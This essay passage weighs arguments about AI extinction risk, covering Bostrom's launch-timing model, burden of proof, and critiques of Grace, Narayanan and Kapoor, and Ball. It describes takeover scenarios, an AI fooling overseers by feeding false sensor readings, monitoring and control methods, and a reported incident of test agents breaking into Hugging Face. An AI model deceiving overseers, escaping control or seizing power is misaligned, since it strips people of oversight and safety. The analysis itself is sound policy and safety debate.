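A government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk. If a precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 1%, a government that rejects it as not worthwhile is acting as if the risk were below 1%. But the government doesn't need an exact figure. If reasonable estimates run from 0.5% to 20%, safety research that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.2% is justified on all of them, and a ban that is worthwhile only above 30% is justified on none. The dispute over the estimates needs settling only if the risk at which a policy becomes worthwhile lies between 0.5% and 20%.

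Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security would qualify. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on their essay fairly asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain, and whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The unreliability of the forecasts is a reason not to use them to justify restrictions, but the claim that restrictions make people less safe needs separate evidence.

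Another reader raised a problem with quoting a single probability. The case for a policy depends on how much the policy changes the risk. We can ask what an asteroid would do if nobody acted, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster who says 10% should therefore explain how much ordinary commercial safety work the figure assumes. Alexander gives one figure for commercial incentives alone and a lower one for the effort companies actually make.

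### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people treat uncertainty as a reason to relax. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander describes the mistake as saying that nobody knows what will happen, so it will be fine. He was replying to Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction by AI was a distant possibility "just like every other future", and that society should go ahead with AI.

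Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's remarks and considered three. The first is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so the estimated risk should stay very low without strong evidence. Alexander replies that if astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching, it would be worth worrying about even though nobody has a base rate for that. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures and so has about a 1% chance. But the number of futures depends on how finely we divide them, and nothing makes them equally likely. The third is that people should assume a probability of zero until someone proves otherwise. Early in 2020, doctors who reasoned this way said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans, before anyone had studied whether it did.

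Cowen could offer a stronger defence than any of these, which is that proceeding without foreseeing the results has been a good rule, and societies that followed it became richer than those that did not. This argument rests on experience, so it doesn't infer safety from ignorance. But like Pinker's comparison with fires and drownings, it relies on technologies whose harms people could survive and correct, so it is a good guide to AI only if AI's failures are also recoverable.

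Alexander also makes a mistake when he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone completely ignorant about AI can't give a 50% chance to each of the statements that it will kill everyone, that it will lead to a permanent dictatorship, and that it will turn out well. His objection to dividing the future into a hundred equal parts also applies to dividing it into two. Ignorance alone supports neither 1% nor 50%, so his own estimate, which was then 33%, has to rest on specific arguments about AI.

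Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in their main argument, since they say the forecasts are unreliable but never conclude from this that AI is safe.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify acting on a small probability, people can justify almost anything by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers illustrate this problem with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay them with a vast benefit. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a benefit so large that the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

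An action threshold has the same weakness, because it approaches zero as the loss grows. Suppose a precaution would remove a risk completely but do as much harm as a million deaths. If extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, the threshold is about 0.01%. If it also counts as the loss of 10¹⁶ future people, the threshold is one in ten billion, and almost no evidence could bring the risk below it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object to using such reasoning in government because it implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's results support this argument, since he counts only people alive today.

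*Big bang, low bar* replies to the charge of Pascal's mugging that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply for anyone who can defend an estimate of a few per cent, since people take even a 1% chance of dying in surgery seriously. It doesn't help someone who concedes that the risk is one in a billion and then relies on the size of the loss. A substantial risk also doesn't justify every precaution. Even if the risk of extinction is 20%, supporters of a project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing it are still relying on a tiny probability.

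### The lives that delay may cost

The only drawbacks of the precautions discussed so far have been expense and inconvenience. A ban on superintelligence might also let people die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing AI to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously.

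In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it increases average life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The other rows below come from putting different values into his formulas.

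| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years | 97% |
| Success gives 60 years | 33% |
| Success gives 1,400 years, and people discount the future by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 72% |

The model also compares launching now with never launching, while most people who want a pause want to launch later and more safely. Bostrom therefore asks how long it is worth waiting. In his basic timing model, if safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

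One of his simplifications makes waiting look worse than it is. He spreads deaths evenly over the 40 remaining years, so 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in each year of delay. The real figure is 62 million, because most people now alive are not yet old. At the actual death rate, people following the same rule would wait until the risk fell to about 6%, although the death rate would rise as the present population aged.

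About 62 million people die each year, roughly three-quarters of 1% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, then by a rough calculation each year of delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many lives as are lost by waiting. If it would prevent only a tenth of them in its early years, which seems more realistic given how long medical trials take, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

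Critics mostly objected to what Bostrom's paper leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper in support of going faster and, when challenged, retreat to a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Someone replied in the paper's defence that it studies one moral view among several, and that this view could still form part of a better one.

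This view counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note above the forum version, Bostrom says he had meant to cover the aim of minimising existential risk as well, but left it for future work. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will accept a long delay for a small gain in safety. The simplest model also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom remarks that its risk of death can stand for the share of humanity expected to die, and on that reading the model favours a launch that is certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and gives the other four 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would call that an improvement. His later models partly address this by giving less value to extra years in an already long life, and they imply longer delays.

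The results of other economic models also depend on what would happen without AI. Jones found earlier that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Houlden (2024) extended that model in *'The AI Dilemma'* and found that the case for accepting high risks weakens if economies can also grow without advanced AI. Similarly, Bostrom accepts that people could wait much longer for superintelligence if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without its help. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. This is worrying because the people who decide when to launch may have more to gain than everyone else.

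Critics of the extinction forecast can use Bostrom's argument without claiming that the forecast is wrong. The argument adds the harm of delay to the case against a ban, so extinction must be more probable for a ban to be justified. It hardly changes the probability needed to justify safety research, which needn't delay anything.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify it. They therefore place the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions, and examine why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. An equally familiar principle is that people who expose others to a risk of death must justify that, as drug companies must before they sell a new medicine. AI companies want to do something that may endanger everyone, and advocates of a ban want to stop them by force, so the two principles put the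 burden on opposite sides.

It makes more sense to set a separate burden of proof for each proposed precaution. Someone who wants a precaution has to show that the risk is high enough to justify it, and someone who opposes it has to give a reason to think that the risk is lower or that the precaution won't work. The less we would have to give up for the precaution, the less its advocate has to show. If there is real doubt that we would survive superintelligence, Chappell's premise that it has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years is enough to justify urgent investigation, but nowhere near enough to justify a ban.

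This also prevents either side from winning just because the other lacks proof. A critic can't defeat a proposal for safety research by pointing out that nobody has proved extinction likely, nor can an advocate defend a ban by pointing out that nobody has proved superintelligence safe.

### Cheap research and a worldwide ban

Even a small risk of extinction can justify safety research, because the research costs little compared with what it might save and governments can stop funding it if it proves useless. It can also reduce uncertainty about the risk, for instance by testing whether models behave worse when there are no signs that they are being monitored. To show that the research isn't worth funding, a critic needs either to be very confident that the risk is tiny or to have evidence that present research won't help with future systems. The second argument is probably easier to support.

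A worldwide ban needs a much stronger justification. Its advocates have to show that the risk is high, that a ban would remove a large part of it, and that less drastic measures would not do nearly as well. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt their armed forces, so that the work moved to places with less oversight. Countries might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while large training runs stopped, so that AI advanced explosively when the ban ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of state control. He is more favourable to a leading developer pausing to use part of its lead for extra safety work, since this pause would end by itself when competitors caught up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

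These are only possibilities, and an advocate of a ban can fairly ask how likely each one is. Listing many ways for a policy to fail can make failure look more certain than it is, just as listing many routes to extinction can. Some of the obstacles may also shrink. According to a forum summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. If progress is gradual, people will be able to see the danger in existing systems, though sceptics assume it will remain abstract. An agreement reached for that reason would be easier to enforce, because both countries would want it to hold.

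Waiting for such evidence is dangerous because a ban is useless after the point of no return. A government that is unsure about a ban can fund work now that would let it impose one later. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Studying how to carry out those inspections costs about as much as other research, and governments could start it even if the risk were far too low to justify a ban.

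## Criteria for a persuasive counterargument, applied to three strong ones

How much a critic has to show depends on the precaution in dispute, so an argument too weak to rule out safety research may still defeat a ban. Whatever the precaution, readers can judge a counterargument by the same eight criteria:

1. The critic identifies the claim under attack and states it in words its defenders would accept. Otherwise they can reply that nobody believes it, and they will often be right.
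2. The critic denies something that the minimal version of the case needs. If defenders can drop the disputed claim and still recommend the same precautions, refuting it changes very little.
3. The critic deals with other routes to the same outcome, because closing one route leaves the risk from the rest.
4. The critic's reasoning would not also have dismissed dangers that proved real. People who ignore every unprecedented warning are usually right, but they have no protection against the exceptions.
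5. The critic says roughly how far the probability should fall. "Less likely than you think" could mean a drop from 90% to 80% or from 2% to 0.01%, and these support different decisions.
6. The critic allows for being wrong, since that possibility may account for most of the risk that remains.
7. The critic says what evidence would overturn the argument. This shows what the argument rules out and tells governments what to watch for.
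8. The critic says which policies fall with the forecast and which are still worthwhile.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a set of rules for criticism that he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Under these rules, a critic should restate the opponent's position so well that the opponent wishes they had put it that way, list the points of agreement, and mention anything learnt from the opponent before criticising. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which measures much the same skill. People write as if they held the opposing view, and they pass if judges can't tell them from those who really hold it. Passing doesn't show that someone's own view is right. The participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration could list each other's best arguments and still disagreed.

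The criteria about the minimal version and about evidence draw partly on double crux, a technique taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California. Two people who disagree look for a second claim they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind on the original question if they changed their mind on the second claim. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* shows one person's half of the exercise. Its author believed all three premises of the basic case, decided that giving up any of them would change their view of the risk, and went through Grace's objections one by one looking for a reason to give one up.

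The other criteria, and the list as a whole, are synthesized from mistakes that critics and forecasters made in recent debates. The criteria don't all matter equally. A critic who could prove that no AI will ever overpower humanity could ignore most of them.

### Grace's gaps in the basic case

Grace objects to the premise about goals because "goal-directed" can mean very different things. A perfect maximiser would take every opportunity to advance its goal, but no physical system can compute what that requires. She imagines a range of systems that starts with a thermostat, moves on to one that also controls the windows, and has near its far end a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Companies want AI that can plan without constant help, but they have reason to stop well short of the far end, because if a maximiser with a slightly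 wrong goal is as dangerous as forecasters say, milder versions will cause their owners trouble too. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Forecasters also expect systems with inconsistent preferences to make themselves more consistent. Grace replies that the repair may not work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

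Grace objects to the premise about bad goals because small differences from human values may not matter. People disagree about values even after long reflection, so human values span a range, and being ruled by an AI whose values fall within it would be no worse than being ruled by another person's values. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out one component, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet AI systems trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory does, and a person writing down human values from memory might omit one in the same way. She also points out that only long-term goals make it worthwhile to take over the universe. Someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess won't stop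 to gather resources.

She challenges the premise that AI could prevail by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge and cooperation that built up over generations. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of his time. So a machine being somewhat smarter than one human is not a good reason to expect it to invent better weapons than a whole society. The machine may also lack money, allies, legal rights and people's trust.

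Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer the point about goals without mentioning maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, and they argue that the danger depends on how hard the objective is. A self-driving car can cross town without inventing anything, but a system that achieves what all of humanity has failed to achieve must find a new method, and many new methods involve gathering resources or manipulating people. Competition makes the objectives harder, because once one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other needs AI that can beat it.

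They accept that some small errors in values are harmless, which a short calculation confirms. Let U measure how good an outcome really is and U′ the AI's estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses outcome a, which scores highest on U′, while b is really the best, then

U(a) ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

People therefore lose at most 2ε. Jenner and Treutlein worry about errors that are absent in most situations but enormous in a few. Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 plans whose real value is between 0 and 100. It judges 999 of them perfectly but gives a score of 1,000 to a worthless plan that feeds false readings to the sensors people use to check on it. Its average error is only one point, but it will choose the worthless plan. This also weakens the comparison with faces. An AI can produce typical faces by imitating photographs, but imitation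 can't take it beyond human performance. If it instead searches for the image that a face detector rates highest, it finds the detector's mistakes, and the result isn't a face.

Their reply to her third group of objections is less successful. They say that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, even if the early ones can't. One reader objected that the ability needed for a takeover also keeps rising, because people gain experience and can use some AI systems to watch others. Weapons have made each soldier far more powerful over the centuries, but no single soldier can take over even a small city. The reader thought the question was whether AI systems would conspire with each other. One of the two authors agreed that their reply hadn't dealt with this well, and turned to a slower danger. In that scenario, AI systems rarely break laws in ways people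 notice, and humans legally own everything but find it ever harder to get what they want.

They also accepted another reader's point that humanity doesn't have to reach a state of permanent safety. If the risk of extinction is 0.5% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, it never adds up to more than 1%. They argue only that catastrophe is likely eventually if nobody makes big advances in alignment, and set aside how hard those advances would be.

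Grace states the argument she criticizes so well that Jenner and Treutlein say they would make roughly the same case themselves, with a few changes. She also does more than most critics to say what would prove her wrong, because she describes how the world might look if each gap mattered. In one scenario, most customers want systems that transform an input without trying to bring anything about, as GPT and DALL-E did in 2022. That scenario fits the world poorly now that programmers supervise agents that write their code. In another, AI systems behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable and rarely do anything shocking. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this scenario, though the agents doing ordinary work support it.

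Her reasoning would not have dismissed Covid-19 either. When forecasters say that AI will improve itself in a feedback loop, she asks how fast the loop runs. In early 2020, doctors could roughly estimate how fast the virus was spreading.

Grace doesn't say how much the gaps in her list matter. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but that she can't see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. That conclusion contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares but is compatible with Alexander's 20% estimate. A reader who puts the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 50% could both agree with everything she wrote. Her list would be more useful if she estimated how likely each gap is to save humanity and said whether any policy should change as a result.

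### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes an alternative future. It is by Narayanan and Kapoor, who had earlier argued against basing policy on extinction probabilities. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and changing organisations and laws to suit them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them. AlphaZero learnt chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

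In a separate argument about safety, they say that the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can build very capable AI without giving it much power. They also doubt that, at most real tasks, AI will outperform people who have AI tools by the wide margin it has in chess. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, engineers can control AI without relying on it to share human values, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each program access only to what its task requires.

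On this view, a paperclip maximiser would fail its early tests. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would go back to its designers long before anyone trusted it with a factory. An AI that deceives its testers is a harder case, but Narayanan and Kapoor still consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception, and protect the infrastructure that a hostile system would have to attack.

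Scott Alexander and the rest of the *AI 2027* team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, the *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly. A company that builds a model can use it for research straight away, even if hospitals and factories are slow to adopt it.

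On control, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats to data into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password stops everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies that face such opponents also worry about their own staff's loyalty, and the AI Futures Project thinks people will have to worry about the loyalty of AI systems too. It accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability. But the comparison with Mossad assumes that AI will become an opponent of that strength, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

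Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They dispute the evidence of rapid adoption, noting that surveys of doctors count transcribing dictated notes as AI use. The share of doctors who had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are good evidence against rapid adoption by doctors, but they don't measure adoption by AI companies, whose use of their own models matters most to the scenario.

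The two sides also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is a crux. It is one for the AI Futures Project, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't one for them, because a better-designed system would still face external obstacles such as experiments, institutions and access to resources. It therefore seems to fail as a double crux. But in a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, and new events could undermine that judgment more easily than any other part of their case.

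The July 2026 break-in is already a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, which gives companies, customers and regulators many chances to intervene. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so customers and regulators had no chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI failed to apply ordinary methods, such as isolating the agents properly and watching them. That reply is plausible, and it supports their view that such methods are worth having. It is harder to reconcile with their claim in the guide that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. If a leading developer can fail at control without noticing, the hard part may be getting people to use the methods every time.

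*AI as Normal Technology* gives no probabilities and presents its account as the median outcome. A median reveals very little about extremes, so someone could agree that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still accept Hubinger's 10%. In slides with the same title, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track", which doesn't settle whether 10% is too high.

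They do call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project thinks they are suggesting that governments should neglect speculative risks, as some people neglected Covid-19 in early March 2020 because it might not spread outside China as it had in Wuhan.

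The comparison would be fair if Narayanan and Kapoor recommended doing nothing, but they recommend more research on the risks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and duties to report incidents. Their asteroid example does show, however, why a speculative risk can deserve priority. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 because a 2% chance of impact was too high to ignore, and if the measurements had raised that chance instead of lowering it, governments would have needed a plan.

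Their treatment of policy is the best of the three. They separate measures that help whether or not AI is normal from measures that help only if it is, such as releasing powerful models openly. They admit that the second kind could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still want governments to pursue it, cautiously and ready to change course. They reject attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same faults. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, grants that their policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is abnormal, the West can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. It also rightly points out that AI may begin to affect society gradually and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies.

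Two additions would help their case most. The first is an analysis of military AI, which they exclude even though armed forces are among the most likely to give a machine dangerous powers, and nuclear weapons changed the world without the slow spread that electricity needed. The second is a description of the breakthrough that would count against their view. They tell readers that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, which is reasonable for a better chatbot. But they also say that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale, so readers need to know when to take the rival view more seriously.

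### Ball's case against a takeover

Dean Ball (2026), in *2023*, subtitled *Or, Why I am Not a Doomer*, concedes much more about the technology. He expects machines more intelligent than humans, probably within ten years. He argues that even a misaligned AI that wanted to take over the world and faced no special safeguards would fail, because intelligence is not the same as knowledge.

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data. A more intelligent person finds better patterns or needs less data to find them. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball but would do worse on a modern biology test. Ball doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would have invented all of modern science, because most interesting facts don't follow from first principles.

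Ball's main example is a dry planet with mountains that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He says no intelligence could study a map and predict exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years. The process has no shortcut, so anyone who wants the answer has to wait. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and Ball thinks it arises often in complex systems, including cells, ecosystems and economies. People learn about these systems through experiments and new businesses, which take time and money. Other knowledge is hidden, such as some of what the chipmaker TSMC knows. Part of it is secret by law, and part exists only across the company's workforce, so that no employee could write it down.

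Ball concludes that a takeover has too many steps that require capital, hidden knowledge, success with unpredictable systems, and getting past human oversight. He relies on the combination of these obstacles and doesn't claim that any one is decisive.

A reader replied beneath the essay that Ball had greatly overstated what taking over the world requires, since nobody needs to predict every river to do it. The takeover in *AI 2027* relies on ordinary politics, factory building and biological weapons. Humans already run the whole economy without perfect foresight, and even make the extraordinarily complicated machines that print computer chips. The reader agreed that a takeover is unlikely if AI can't do all that work, largely because the AI couldn't survive afterwards without people. So Ball has to argue that AI will stop improving before it can do that work, and should say which jobs it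 will remain unable to do.

This is the best reply to Ball, and his own essay strengthens it. He says experiments limit how fast anyone can learn, but he has long promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of them in parallel. The experiments would still take time, but running them this way would weaken the obstacle he relies on. He also imagines a future Claude built into so much American infrastructure that life without it is hard to picture, and says nobody knows how much harder alignment would then become. An AI in that position would already have the access that his argument assumes it would struggle to get.

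His argument from the number of steps would also have failed in the past. When Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, an adviser to the emperor could have said that the invaders lacked money, local knowledge and any understanding of a vast and complicated society. The Spaniards found local allies, exploited a civil war, and benefited from diseases that Europeans had already brought to the continent. The conquest owed little to superior intelligence, so it doesn't refute Ball's main claim, but it does show that a long list of obstacles is weak evidence when the attacker can recruit help and take advantage of luck.

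Ball fairly describes some of Yudkowsky's claims, such as that a superintelligence could work out relativity from a few frames of a falling apple, or could quickly develop molecular machines and use them to take over the world. But someone can fear AI without believing either claim. Ball's argument is strong against a sudden takeover by an AI starting from nothing. It is much weaker against Grace's slow route, because AI systems that work inside companies can learn what those companies know and never have to fight anyone.

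The difference affects how far an estimate should fall. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 20%, with 12 percentage points from a sudden takeover and 8 from a gradual one. If Ball persuades the reader that three-quarters of the sudden takeovers would fail, the estimate drops to 3 + 8, or 11%. Ball says only that existential risk is "highly unlikely". He accepts that he could be wrong about alignment, which he expects to remain a problem that people muddle through, but he expresses no doubt that a misaligned AI would fail to take over.

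He says he would change his mind and support a ban on AI development if he thought an AI could go from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery almost overnight. This is a clear answer, but nobody could wait to see such a leap before imposing the ban. An earlier sign would be more useful, such as an AI that repeatedly got difficult experiments right at the first attempt, or one that ran a factory without human help.

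Ball rejects pauses and bans but still expects malicious users of AI to do serious and possibly catastrophic harm, and he criticises those opponents of the doomers who deny almost every unfamiliar risk. He also objects to government control over alignment because he considers choosing an AI's values a form of speech, which the US constitution protects. That objection does not depend on his forecast, since even a dangerous technology can raise free speech questions.

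### Strengths, omissions and overlap

| Criterion | Grace | Narayanan and Kapoor | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target that defenders accept | Yes | Partly, since they mostly describe a rival worldview | Yes for Yudkowsky, no for more modest forecasters |
| Denies something the minimal version needs | No, she accepts that concern is reasonable | Yes, if people can control AI without aligning it | Only for sudden takeover |
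| Other routes | Fast and slow takeover, but no human misuse | Most of them, but no military AI | Leaves misuse standing and gradual loss of control unanswered |
| Past dangers | Would not have dismissed Covid-19 | Safe if "speculative" means "investigate", unsafe if it means "ignore" | Would have underrated Pizarro |
| Size of the fall in probability | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Own error | Admits that others may have filled the gaps | Admitted in a footnote and reflected in the policies | Admitted for alignment only |
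| Overturning evidence | Described for nearly every gap | A few predictions, with no clear breaking point | Stated, but it would come too late |
| Policies | Not discussed | Discussed in detail | Bans and pauses fall, work on misuse remains |

None of the three counterarguments indicates how far a forecaster's estimate should fall. Narayanan and Kapoor omit this on principle, because they consider such estimates meaningless. They could still describe their argument's force in other terms, for instance by saying whether it should persuade a government that favours inspecting AI companies to abandon that policy.

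Someone who finds all three persuasive should be careful about adding them together, because they overlap. Ball, and Narayanan and Kapoor, rely on much the same obstacles outside the AI: slow experiments, institutions that keep humans involved, and knowledge that isn't on the internet. If Ball's essay halves a reader's estimate of the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology shouldn't halve it again. Grace's point about limits to intelligence also overlaps with theirs, but her point about values doesn't, because AI with acceptable values would be safe even if it met no obstacles. That leaves about two independent reasons for reassurance, one about obstacles and one about values. The Mechanize essay by Barnett and his colleagues mostly adds to the one about values.

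### The same criteria applied to the case for extinction

The defenders of the forecast don't always state their opponents' views well either. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Alexander talks past them, and on one point they are clearly right. The AI Futures Project quotes their prediction about forecasting elections and answers that humans evolving on the African savannah were under no pressure to become perfect forecasters. That would be a good reply to someone who thought evolution had set the limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human ability depends on tools and so isn't fixed by biology. Jenner and Treutlein do better, since they answer Grace section by section and list the points on which a sceptic might reasonably disagree.

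A forecaster covers the other routes by considering every way people might survive. Cappelen and his co-authors tried to do this with their four survival stories, and Bentham's Bulldog did it with five safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares say every existing plan will fail, which leaves out plans nobody has made yet. They do treat a ban as a way to survive, and it is the one they recommend.

As a counterpart to the criterion about real dangers, a good argument for catastrophe should not predict catastrophes that never came. Grace tests this by replacing "superhuman AI" with "corporation" throughout the basic case. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from those of humanity, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they can do things that no individual can. If the argument worked as stated, corporations should already have taken control of the future from us. They cause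 real problems, but people mostly keep these under control.

Jenner and Treutlein answer that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each consists of relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate, while AI systems can grow far more capable. This is a reasonable answer, and it shows that the basic case needs an extra premise about how far and how fast AI will surpass us. It also gives critics a specific claim to dispute. If AI systems turn out to be as hard to coordinate as employees, the comparison with corporations becomes reassuring.

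The forecasters are better than their critics at giving numbers. Carlsmith and Alexander both say how likely they think disaster is, and Carlsmith, unlike Hubinger, shows which premises produce his figure. The most confident forecasters allow least for error. Jenner and Treutlein are more careful. They think any goal ambitious enough to make the world permanently safe from AI would be dangerous to give an AI, but admit that this belief rests on fuzzy intuitions and could be an important point of disagreement.

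Some forecasters offer better tests of their claims than others. The AI Futures Project, which complains that Narayanan and Kapoor won't give a date for transformative AI, said in 2025 that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. If that hasn't happened by 2036, the project will have been wrong about something central. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no comparable test of their claim about what a superintelligence would want.

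Under this criterion, a critic has to say which precautions would no longer be worthwhile if the forecast were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares are very clear about policy, but forecasters should also say which precautions would still be worthwhile if their forecast were only half right.
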